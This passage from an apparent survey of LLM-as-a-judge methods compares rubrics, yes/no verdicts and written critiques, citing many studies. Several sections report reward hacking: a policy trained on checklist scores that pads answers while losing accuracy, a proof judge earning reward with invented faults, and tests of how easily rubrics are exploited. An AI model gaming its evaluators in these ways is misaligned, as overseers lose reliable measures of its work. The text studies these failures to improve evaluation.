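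It may be possible to select criteria better. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a bank of criteria from about 36,600 human preferences and trained a small network to pick six for each question. Their judge scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% using human rubrics. Some of RubricBench's pairs come from the same dataset as these preferences. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the learned criteria may still suit that source especially well. When they reproduced Shen and colleagues' method, it scored only 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% that the same judge got with rubrics it wrote itself. The large gain from refined rubrics on JudgeBench therefore may not generalize.

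### A judge's favour for its own family

Judges tend to overrate answers from themselves and from related models. A checklist might be expected to prevent this, since checking whether a text contains a comma leaves little room for taste. Pombal and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. Each model wrote answers and judged the answers of all 12. Two of their benchmarks have criteria that a program can verify. The first, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For the second, they took 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and turned the 5,685 tests for those problems into criteria.

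The measure of favouritism uses only criteria that an answer really fails. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so 1 means no favouritism. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges scored above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, most were clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. GPT-5 also passed the failures of related models about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models.

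GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so its ratio compares two small error rates. Its own mistakes might also be harder to catch than other models'. To check, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and 0 in the easiest, so difficulty explains some of the effect but not most of it. Whether a judge recognizes an answer as its own may matter more. Among the open-weight judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 1.9 for answers that a judge identified as its own and 0.7 for those it didn't.

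Pombal and colleagues also compared formats on IFEval, giving open-weight judges the same criteria in each format. Pairwise comparison produced significantly more self-preference than a checklist, perhaps because the judge compares its own answer with another model's. But asking for a single number, the fraction of criteria met, did about as well as the checklist. The advantage seems to come from judging answers separately, and splitting the judgment into criteria seems to add little. Judging one criterion at a time even produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all together.

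No program can check HealthBench answers, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the smallest Gemma model gave itself 10.9. The two Llama judges were harder on themselves than on others. Criteria that describe faults were more prone to self-preference, as were those about communication and emergency referrals. A vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference, cutting the LiveCodeBench ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.2 to 4.2.

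### What a rubric leaves out

Critics object that a rubric only moves the vague judgment to whoever writes and weights the criteria, and the judge then ignores anything that person forgot. The weights are a problem even if every criterion is sound. One sample rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood. It gives 5 of its 22 positive points for recommending a safe dose of about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate, although the standard formula produces 780. An answer that never states the safe dose can still earn the other 17 points and score 77%.

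*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how edits to a model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed their scores on a weighted checklist. Naming an extra medical item, with no analysis, raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy trained on such scores learned to exploit them. Its coverage of HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' separate criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

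Giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a related group, without rewording the criteria, recovered a third of the loss, so part of the loss came from how the scores were added up. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and attribute it to what the rubrics left out. Strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong judges without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise, and the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content.

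Judges also misapply clear criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues categorized 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit and three stronger models all did not. In a third of these cases, the answer met only one of the criterion's two requirements. In RubricBench, one judge wrote that an answer failed a mandatory criterion but still chose it for its better explanation.

### Testing the rubric itself

Defenders of rubrics reply that because the criteria are written down, people can test and fix them like any other measuring instrument. Educators have done this for decades. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) cites a 1975 method in which a panel of experts judges whether each item is essential. If 8 of 10 experts say an item is essential, its content validity ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6, and if only 5 do, the ratio is 0.

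Judges who use the same rubric can agree and all be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that a rubric works. Some edits to a rubric improve agreement. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, found that examples and added context increased agreement between people and AI judges, while complexity tended to reduce it. But according to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), clustered errors can also raise a standard reliability statistic. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges on edits that either preserved or changed a text's meaning. On scales from 0 to 1, seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when the meaning stayed the same, but only 0.319 for changing it when the meaning changed.

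*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests reusable rubrics in four ways: whether the criteria are well formed, whether judges agree, whether the rubric helps predict human preferences, and how easy it is to exploit. For the last test, one model writes answers that should score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and another model confirms the violation. None of the six rubric sources compared was best on every test. The source with the second-highest agreement was the easiest to exploit, with 52% of attacks succeeding. The source with the lowest agreement was the hardest to exploit, with 30% succeeding, but its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts.

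The tests also guided repairs. Dropping criteria that didn't point towards the answers people preferred raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Rewriting criteria to close loopholes, for example by stating what not to reward, cut successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0% with almost no loss of agreement. These gains are modest, and when human annotators checked the violations reported by the model that confirmed the attacks, they found it was right only 73% of the time.

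This reply only partly answers the objection. An audit can expose a missing criterion if the omission shows up in human preferences or in an attack, but it then relies on the people who supplied the preferences. Roy and colleagues exclude rubrics for rules that should override preferences, such as safety limits. Sun and colleagues' learned criteria also fall furthest behind human ones on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

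## The case for yes/no verification

In yes/no verification, an overseer gives a single yes or no on the whole answer, rather than one for each criterion as in a checklist. Its advocates like it mainly because everyone knows what the verdict means. Husain and Shankar, in *AI Evals*, a guide for people who test AI products, recommend pass/fail verdicts over ratings from 1 to 5. People disagree about the boundary between a 3 and a 4, and raters can choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision. Cho, Chawla and colleagues, in *Ask, Don't Judge*, raise a related problem, that a developer can't tell what would turn a 4.5 into a 5.

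A yes or no also leads directly to a decision. A product can show or withhold an answer, and a data filter can keep or discard it, without anyone choosing a pass mark. In an earlier version of Husain's advice, which Willison (2024) summarises, one expert answers "Did the AI achieve the desired outcome?" for each output and writes down the reasons. Developers can then check an AI judge against the expert's verdicts.

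Checking is simpler still when the right answers are already known. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o used the known answers to mark responses CORRECT or INCORRECT. Two of the researchers marked 235 of the same responses, and GPT-4o agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%.

Yes/no verdicts let a researcher count a judge's missed violations and false alarms separately, a distinction that overall agreement hides. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that checked 1,000 outputs, 83 of which were violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable outputs, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second was right more often overall (90% against 85%), but only because most outputs were acceptable. Averaging each judge's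 two rates puts the first ahead, 81% to 75%. In simulations, choosing a judge by this average identified the best judge for ranking policies 75% of the time, compared with 68% when choosing by overall accuracy.

### Judges that approve too much

Jain and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on their 366 faulty student programs, and then had each model judge the feedback from all 14. Each judge saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected program, the test results and the feedback. It had to analyse each piece of feedback before calling it valid or invalid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 pieces, so Jain and colleagues could compute how often the judges accepted invalid feedback and how often they rejected valid feedback.

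Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also approved the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness bias. It is easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid. On this data, a judge that approves 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the invalid feedback is right 91% of the time, while a judge that approves everything is right 92.5% of the time.

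The study used only yes/no questions, so it can't show whether that format made the judges lenient. But the format did expose their leniency, because a false acceptance rate can be calculated from yes/no answers without first choosing a pass mark, as scores from 1 to 10 would require.

### Vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each policy's feedback was valid. The worst single judge's estimate was off by 17.6 percentage points for one policy. A majority vote of the 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, largely because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable. Repairing most of these cut the largest error to 4.8 points, but the majority vote still caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

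Their alternative, the minority veto, rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Its largest error was 2.8 points on the repaired data and 4.4 points on the original data. Finding that four was the best threshold required human labels.

The veto estimates the share of valid feedback much better than it catches bad feedback, because when about 93% of the feedback is valid, the bad feedback it passes nearly offsets the valid feedback it rejects. With the same error rates, it would pass 85% of a policy's feedback even if only 60% were valid.

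All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, so no way of counting their votes could have caught it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) attributes failures like this to blind spots that judges share with each other and with the policy. It recommends measuring false acceptance on the policy's own mistakes, since a judge may easily catch mistakes made up for a test.

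The second remedy is a regression that jointly estimates every judge's error rates and every policy's share of valid feedback. It uses 196 observed pass rates, one for each pair of judge and policy, to estimate 42 unknowns: one share for each of the 14 policies and two rates for each of the 14 judges. The regression fits these unknowns to the pass rates, with a penalty for departing from values estimated from the human labels. The penalty is ten times heavier for a judge's rate of catching bad feedback than for its rate of passing good feedback.

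With no human labels, the regression was off by up to 15.8 points. Labels for one policy made it about as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points, averaged over six tests that each used five labelled policies to estimate the sixth. Five of the six policies had similar shares of valid feedback (92.8% to 95.4%), so ignoring the judges and guessing that each policy matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of only 2.3 points. The regression roughly halves that error, which is a real gain but a smaller one than the comparison with 15.8 suggests.

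### Correcting a pass rate

With only one judge, the correction takes a few lines of algebra. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) take it from the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a 1978 method for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

Let θ be the true share of good answers, *q*₁ the rate at which the judge passes good answers and *q*₀ the rate at which it fails bad ones. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the share passed, *p*, is

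*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

*p* = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

A judge like those in the feedback study, with *q*₁ = 0.96 and *q*₀ = 0.25, would pass 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.876, or 87.6%, of the answers from a policy that is right 60% of the time. The formula recovers the policy's true accuracy from that pass rate: (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21 = 0.6.

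This judge would pass 75% of the answers from a policy that is always wrong and 96% from one that is always right, so all policies' pass rates fall within 21 points of each other. As Collot and colleagues point out, the judge multiplies every difference in accuracy between policies by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, here 0.21. If a policy's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, its pass rate rises by only 2.1 points.

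### Dividing by a small number

Undoing this shrinkage means dividing by 0.21, so if the observed pass rate is one point too high, the estimate is 4.8 points too high. Errors in *q*₀ also change the estimate. If a researcher measures *q*₀ as 0.20 instead of 0.25, the estimate falls from 60% to 48%, and if they measure it as 0.30, the estimate rises to 68%. Errors of this size are likely. Husain and Shankar suggest testing a judge on 30 to 50 failing examples, and with 40 of them, a *q*₀ of 0.25 has a standard error of about 7 points.

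When *q*₀ + *q*₁ equals 1, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often. Every policy then gets the same pass rate, and the formula divides zero by zero. Lee and colleagues show how the uncertainty grows on the way there. With *n* judged answers, and human labels for *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad ones,

variance ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

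In the example, 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind give a standard error of 11 points. With a judge whose *q*₀ = 0.90, the standard error would fall to 2.6 points, almost entirely because the denominator would be larger.

Someone with 200 human labels could also skip the judge and estimate the policy's accuracy directly from the labels, with a standard error of 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is worth using. If its two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

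In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handle transactions caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people had found. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, with no false alarms, we can correct for the faults it misses and estimate a true fault rate of around 50%. But in one batch the judge flagged nothing, so there was no figure to correct, and the true rate could have been almost anything.

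### Error rates that don't transfer

The correction saves the most labour when a researcher measures the two rates once and reuses them for each new policy. Lee and colleagues assume that the rates stay the same, and the regression depends on the same assumption.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, show how badly this can fail. They had 15 models solve problems with known answers and judge each other's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model can make an early mistake and reason consistently from it to a wrong answer. Suppose the strong model is right 60% of the time and *q*₁ is 0.96 for both models. The verifier would then pass 90.8% of the strong model's solutions. A researcher who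 corrected that rate using the *q*₀ of 0.68 measured on the weak model would estimate the strong model's accuracy at 92%, which is slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected rate.

How often a judge passes good answers depends more on the difficulty of the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solve the problem themselves and may reject a correct solution because it differs from their own wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites false rejection rates of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest.

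Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on another model can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Using each model's own rates gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been fair, because it was assessing the reasoning, while Fiedler scored only whether the final choice was right.

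Fiedler correctly found Gemma ahead using a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model and gives the judge's verdicts less weight the worse the judge is. Even this method overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at 14.9 points.

### What one bit leaves out

A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so a policy can go from hopeless to nearly right while its pass rate stays at zero. Even when the pass rate changes, it is a less efficient measure than a good score. If scores were accurate apart from normally distributed noise, a researcher who split them into passes and fails at the median would need about 57% more answers to detect the same small difference between policies. Husain claims that ratings need larger samples, but this can be true only if ratings are much less consistent than that ideal.

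AI judges' ratings seem to carry less information than their scales allow. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10 separated only three levels of quality. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a five-point scale made judges modestly more reliable on qualities such as naturalness, but a seven-point scale gave no consistent further gain. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested three scales and found that judges agreed with people most on the 0-to-5 scale. These results are evidence against fine scales, but they don't show that two levels are better than five.

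A better argument for the binary verdict is that it makes the threshold explicit. Anyone who acts on a score eventually needs a cut-off, and Huang and Zhou's conference papers showed how much can depend on it. With a yes or no, the cut-off can be set before the judging starts. Under the prompt for GPT-4o's CORRECT and INCORRECT marks, for instance, an answer counted as CORRECT if any part of it was right. Because that rule is written down, a reader who thinks it too generous to an answer that hedges between January and July can dispute it.

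Asking only "Is this answer correct?" leaves the judge to decide how strict to be, and small changes in wording can change how strict it is. Even a clear rule won't settle every case. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies answers for which more than one rating is reasonable. Researchers usually merge several people's ratings of such an answer into one official label, so whether a judge's YES counts as a false acceptance can depend on one rater's vote. The measured *q*₀ and *q*₁ then partly reflect those votes. A yes/no answer also leaves out the judge's doubt, which a written critique can explain and a probability can quantify.

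The detail lost in a yes/no verdict matters little for a filter that only has to release or block each answer. It matters more in best-of-N selection, because if a judge passes six of eight candidates, its verdicts don't show which of the six is best.

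## The case for open critique

If a judge answers NO to the long answer about Earth's orbit, the policy doesn't learn that changing one word would fix it. A critique such as "The date is wrong; Earth is closest in early January" identifies the error and gives the correction. Free text can also identify a fault that nobody thought to put in a rubric. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) describes a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom and a critique noting that the kingdom was in a video game.

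Advocates also argue that a critique is easier to check than an answer. Someone who couldn't find a bug in a long program may recognise it once a critique points to the line. If so, a person or a weak model can use a stronger model's critiques to supervise its work, which they couldn't do with a bare verdict.

Critiques have three uses, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others. A critique can be the final product, which a programmer reads or a policy uses to revise its answer. It can be reasoning that a judge writes before its verdict, meant to improve that verdict. Or it can be a justification that a judge writes after its verdict, which can't improve the verdict but may help someone else check it.

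### Faults caught and faults invented

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to find flaws in summaries. To test the critiques, they had people write summaries with a deliberately subtle flaw and asked other people to list everything wrong with them. These reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% when they could see eight critiques from a model. They could ignore bad suggestions, and the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73% alone, 71% with help).

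The same models could also answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had a flaw. Saunders and colleagues found that the models detected flaws they didn't mention in their critiques, and saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. Asking for faults can also lead a model to find some in a good answer, so it helps to get the yes/no answer first.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, reviewed code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, describe each bug, and then rank several critiques of the altered program. The contractors could check the critiques against the bug descriptions. The team trained a reward model to predict the rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. On programs with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred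 model-written critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time, although the contractors had spent a median of about 50 minutes on each.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. So CriticGPT found real problems that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports didn't lead to a much lower rating.

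McAleese and colleagues describe the trade-off in terms of precision and recall. A critique's precision is the share of its claims that are true, and its recall is the share of the real faults it includes. Suppose a critique of the long answer lists two faults, the date and the statement that the orbit is an ellipse. Its recall is 1, because the date is the only real fault, but its precision is 0.5. They found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a trivial or invented one.

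CriticGPT has a setting that controls this balance. It searches through 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting some of its comments, struck a better balance between the two than the model did alone at any setting. But McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best policy, because finding out would take a separate round of data collection and training for each setting. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better training.

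Trębacz (2025), one of CriticGPT's developers, reported in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a model now reviews every code change proposed inside OpenAI, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. The reviews were much better when the model could see the whole codebase instead of only the changed lines. The positive reactions are good evidence that developers find the reviews useful, but they can't reveal bugs that both the model and the developer missed. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely too much on the reviews and that models may learn to game them.

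### Critiques as instructions for revision

The evidence only partly supports the claim that a critique helps a policy improve its answer. Saunders and colleagues compared revisions based on a critique with revisions made without one, and found that critiques helped only if the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked even better.

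*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) used critiques on a much larger scale to improve mathematical proofs. The system kept the 64 best proofs of a theorem, took eight critiques of each, mostly ones that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof in response to each critique. It repeated this up to 16 times. Experts confirmed that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system never ran without critiques, so it isn't clear how much they contributed.

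Critics in newer systems still miss faults and invent them. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI agent for open mathematical problems. Its critic rejected one solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. On another problem, a critic that had seen the earlier discussion accepted versions of an incomplete solution seven times, while a critic with no memory of it rejected all of those versions.

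### PRIMEAPE and reasoning before the verdict

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a judge agrees with people more often if it writes its reasons first. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in English (1,242 pairs), French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian Bokmål and Yoruba. One person judged each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing A, B or a tie and writing a reason each time. Someone else reviewed the work.

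Twelve AI judges did the same task under four conditions. They ruled on all five criteria in one request or on each in a separate request, and gave either verdicts alone or a sentence or two of reasoning before each verdict.

People chose a tie in 94.6% of the safety judgments, so a judge that always says "tie" looks accurate on safety. Mikhailov and colleagues therefore use macro-F1. For each of the three verdicts, they compute

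F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that match the person's, and recall is the share of the person's uses that the judge reproduces. Macro-F1 is the average of the three. With all criteria in one request and no reasoning, the best judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 49.4 out of 100. Always giving the commonest human verdict would score 28.3.

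The table shows how macro-F1 changed, in points, when the request changed. The last column covers only the seven judges whose verdicts a program could read at least 90% of the time in all four conditions.

| Change to the request | All 12 judges | 7 reliable judges |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reasoning, criteria together | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| Adding reasoning, criteria separate | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Separating the criteria, no reasoning | −0.2 | −0.2 |
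| Separating the criteria, with reasoning | −3.0 | −2.3 |

The average gain of 1.4 points came from the three weakest judges, which gained an average of 7.0 points. Their share of readable verdicts also rose by 10.9 percentage points, so reasoning probably helped them partly by getting them to finish with a proper verdict. The other nine lost about half a point on average. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro already reason before they reply, so asking them for reasons may have added little.

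The loss from adding reasoning to separate requests was largest for truthfulness, at 4.6 points. Judges wrote twice as much per criterion in this condition (65 words against 33). Writing at length about truthfulness may lead a judge to report differences that people don't see. People called 72% of the pairs equally truthful. Mikhailov and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also ran each request only once and used one wording per language for these comparisons. When they tried three wordings without reasoning, the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

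The study measured position and length effects only when judges gave no reasoning, so it can't show whether writing reasons reduces either. When the two answers were swapped, judges kept their verdict 64.8% of the time on average, ranging from 31% for Qwen2.5-7B to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. Judges chose the first answer in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second in both orders in 4.2%. The preference for the first answer was strongest on relevance and weakest on naturalness.

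AI judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people judging the same pairs. On overall quality, AI judges and people hardly differed when the answers were within 25% of each other in length, but the gap grew to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so these differences don't isolate the effect of verbosity.

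### A critic's argument and a weaker judge

A judge can also read another model's critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles. In a separate request, the same model reviewed the solution and argued that it was right or wrong. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct, either from the solution alone or with the critic's argument as well. Hidden tests and known answers determined which solutions were correct.

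In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". The last two columns give the judge's errors as a percentage of all solutions, first without the critique and then with it.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | 17.0 → 7.9 | 4.7 → 3.4 |
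| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | 13.3 → 9.2 | 10.8 → 0.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 21.0 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | 11.3 → 11.1 | 13.8 → 11.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | 13.0 → 14.9 | 3.7 → 3.2 |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. In the first three rows, the critique helped the Qwen judge mostly by leading it to reject more wrong programs, and helped Opus 4.5 by leading it to accept many correct solutions that it had been rejecting.

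Elasky and colleagues think a critique helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held for the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing. In one of them, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% of its correct verdicts when it read only the solution, but in just 16% when it had a critique. The three judges that benefited nearly always did their own checking when they had a critique. These figures come from an AI model's classification of the judges' responses, which no person checked. The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

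The largest gain also depended on a weak baseline. The prompt for the Qwen judge told it to distrust the author and work through an example itself. With a simpler prompt, the judge did better when it saw only the solution, and the gain from adding the critique fell from 18.5 points to 10.1. With the original prompt and Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the gain fell to 4.6. In all these cases, macro-F1 with the critique stayed at about 85.

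The judges that benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's accuracy on the same scale, so a developer who trusted the critic could use its verdict directly and skip the judge. The critic's argument is most useful when the developer trusts the weaker judge more than the critic. Elasky and colleagues never showed the judge the critic's verdict without the argument, so we can't tell how much the argument added.

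The study also offers some indirect evidence on justification after a verdict. When the author and critic then defended their positions, the judges that had benefited from the critique gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases and became no more accurate. When only the author defended its solution, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected fewer solutions (2.5% instead of 21.0%) but wrongly accepted more (27.7% instead of 16.0%). The one-sided defence made the judge more willing to accept solutions, whether or not they were right. Whether a judge should explain itself before or after its verdict in training is a separate question.

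### From a supporting critique to a correct verdict

A critique is consistent with a verdict if someone who reads only the critique would infer that verdict. Consistency doesn't show that the verdict is right. Mikhailov and colleagues tested this by reading 390 of the judges' rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instructions or answers, and inferring each verdict. They inferred the judge's verdict from 84.7% of the rationales when it matched the human verdict, and from 86.6% when it didn't.

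Bayes' rule shows how little this tells us. Let *r* be the share of verdicts that are right, *a* the share of right verdicts with a consistent critique, and *b* the share of wrong verdicts with one. Then

chance that a verdict with a consistent critique is right = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

These judges' critiques supported 84.7% of their right verdicts and 86.6% of their wrong ones. If 60% of a judge's verdicts are right, the share of right verdicts among those with supporting critiques is 0.6 × 0.847 / (0.6 × 0.847 + 0.4 × 0.866) = 59.5%. If critiques supported only 20% of wrong verdicts, the share would be 86%. Consistency between critique and verdict is useful evidence only if judges often contradict themselves when they are wrong.

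In this study, a verdict is "wrong" if it differs from a single annotator's, and some of these verdicts are defensible. One instruction concerned the unique selling points of an online survey tool. The annotator sensibly preferred the more detailed answer, while Gemini-2.5-Pro preferred the other, also sensibly, because the detailed one listed benefits that any online software has.

But judges also write convincing arguments for plainly false verdicts. In one of Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, the program gave the wrong output for an input of 0, and the critic pointed to that input. The gpt-oss judge wrote a table of test cases in which the program handled 0 with a special rule. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

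### Grading the critique itself

A right verdict doesn't guarantee a sound critique either. "NO. Earth's orbit is not an ellipse" is the right verdict on the long answer, for a false reason. Shao and colleagues noticed that a judge of proofs could earn full reward in training this way, by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. They therefore trained a second model on experts' grades of critiques, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Provided that the response is in the right format, the judge's reward becomes

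reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|) × quality of the critique.

Scores and critique-quality grades are each 0, 0.5 or 1. A judge that predicts the right score but gets a 0 for its critique now receives no reward. The average quality grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. But the model that measured this improvement also supplied the training reward, so the judge may partly have learned to write critiques that this particular model grades highly. Grades from experts who took no part in the training would be better evidence.

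Better critiques can also lead to better verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained judges with a similar product of two rewards, one for reaching the right verdict and one for giving the same reasons as people. These judges chose the better answer more often than judges trained on verdicts alone.

Checking whether a critique missed something requires a list of the real faults. McAleese and colleagues had one because they planted the bugs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses experts' notes on where each proof goes wrong, and doesn't penalise a judge for raising further issues after the first fatal error. *R-Align* (2026) applies the same idea to comparisons. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right answer and gives the decisive reason from a reference explanation.

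A reference list may give no credit for a real fault that its writers overlooked, and finding such faults was a large part of the case for open critique. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring the critic to supply evidence, such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check with limited effort. For the long answer, an almanac entry for Earth's closest approach to the Sun would be enough evidence. This procedure can confirm a fault that nobody anticipated, but it can't show that the critic found every fault.

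Shao and colleagues address omissions by having the judge write many independent critiques of each proof. A model then checks the reported faults. If enough critiques with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. They report, without giving a figure, that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The method depends on at least one critique finding the fault, so extra critiques may not help if the judge has a blind spot like the one that Jain and colleagues' 14 judges shared.

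## The case for asking for a probability

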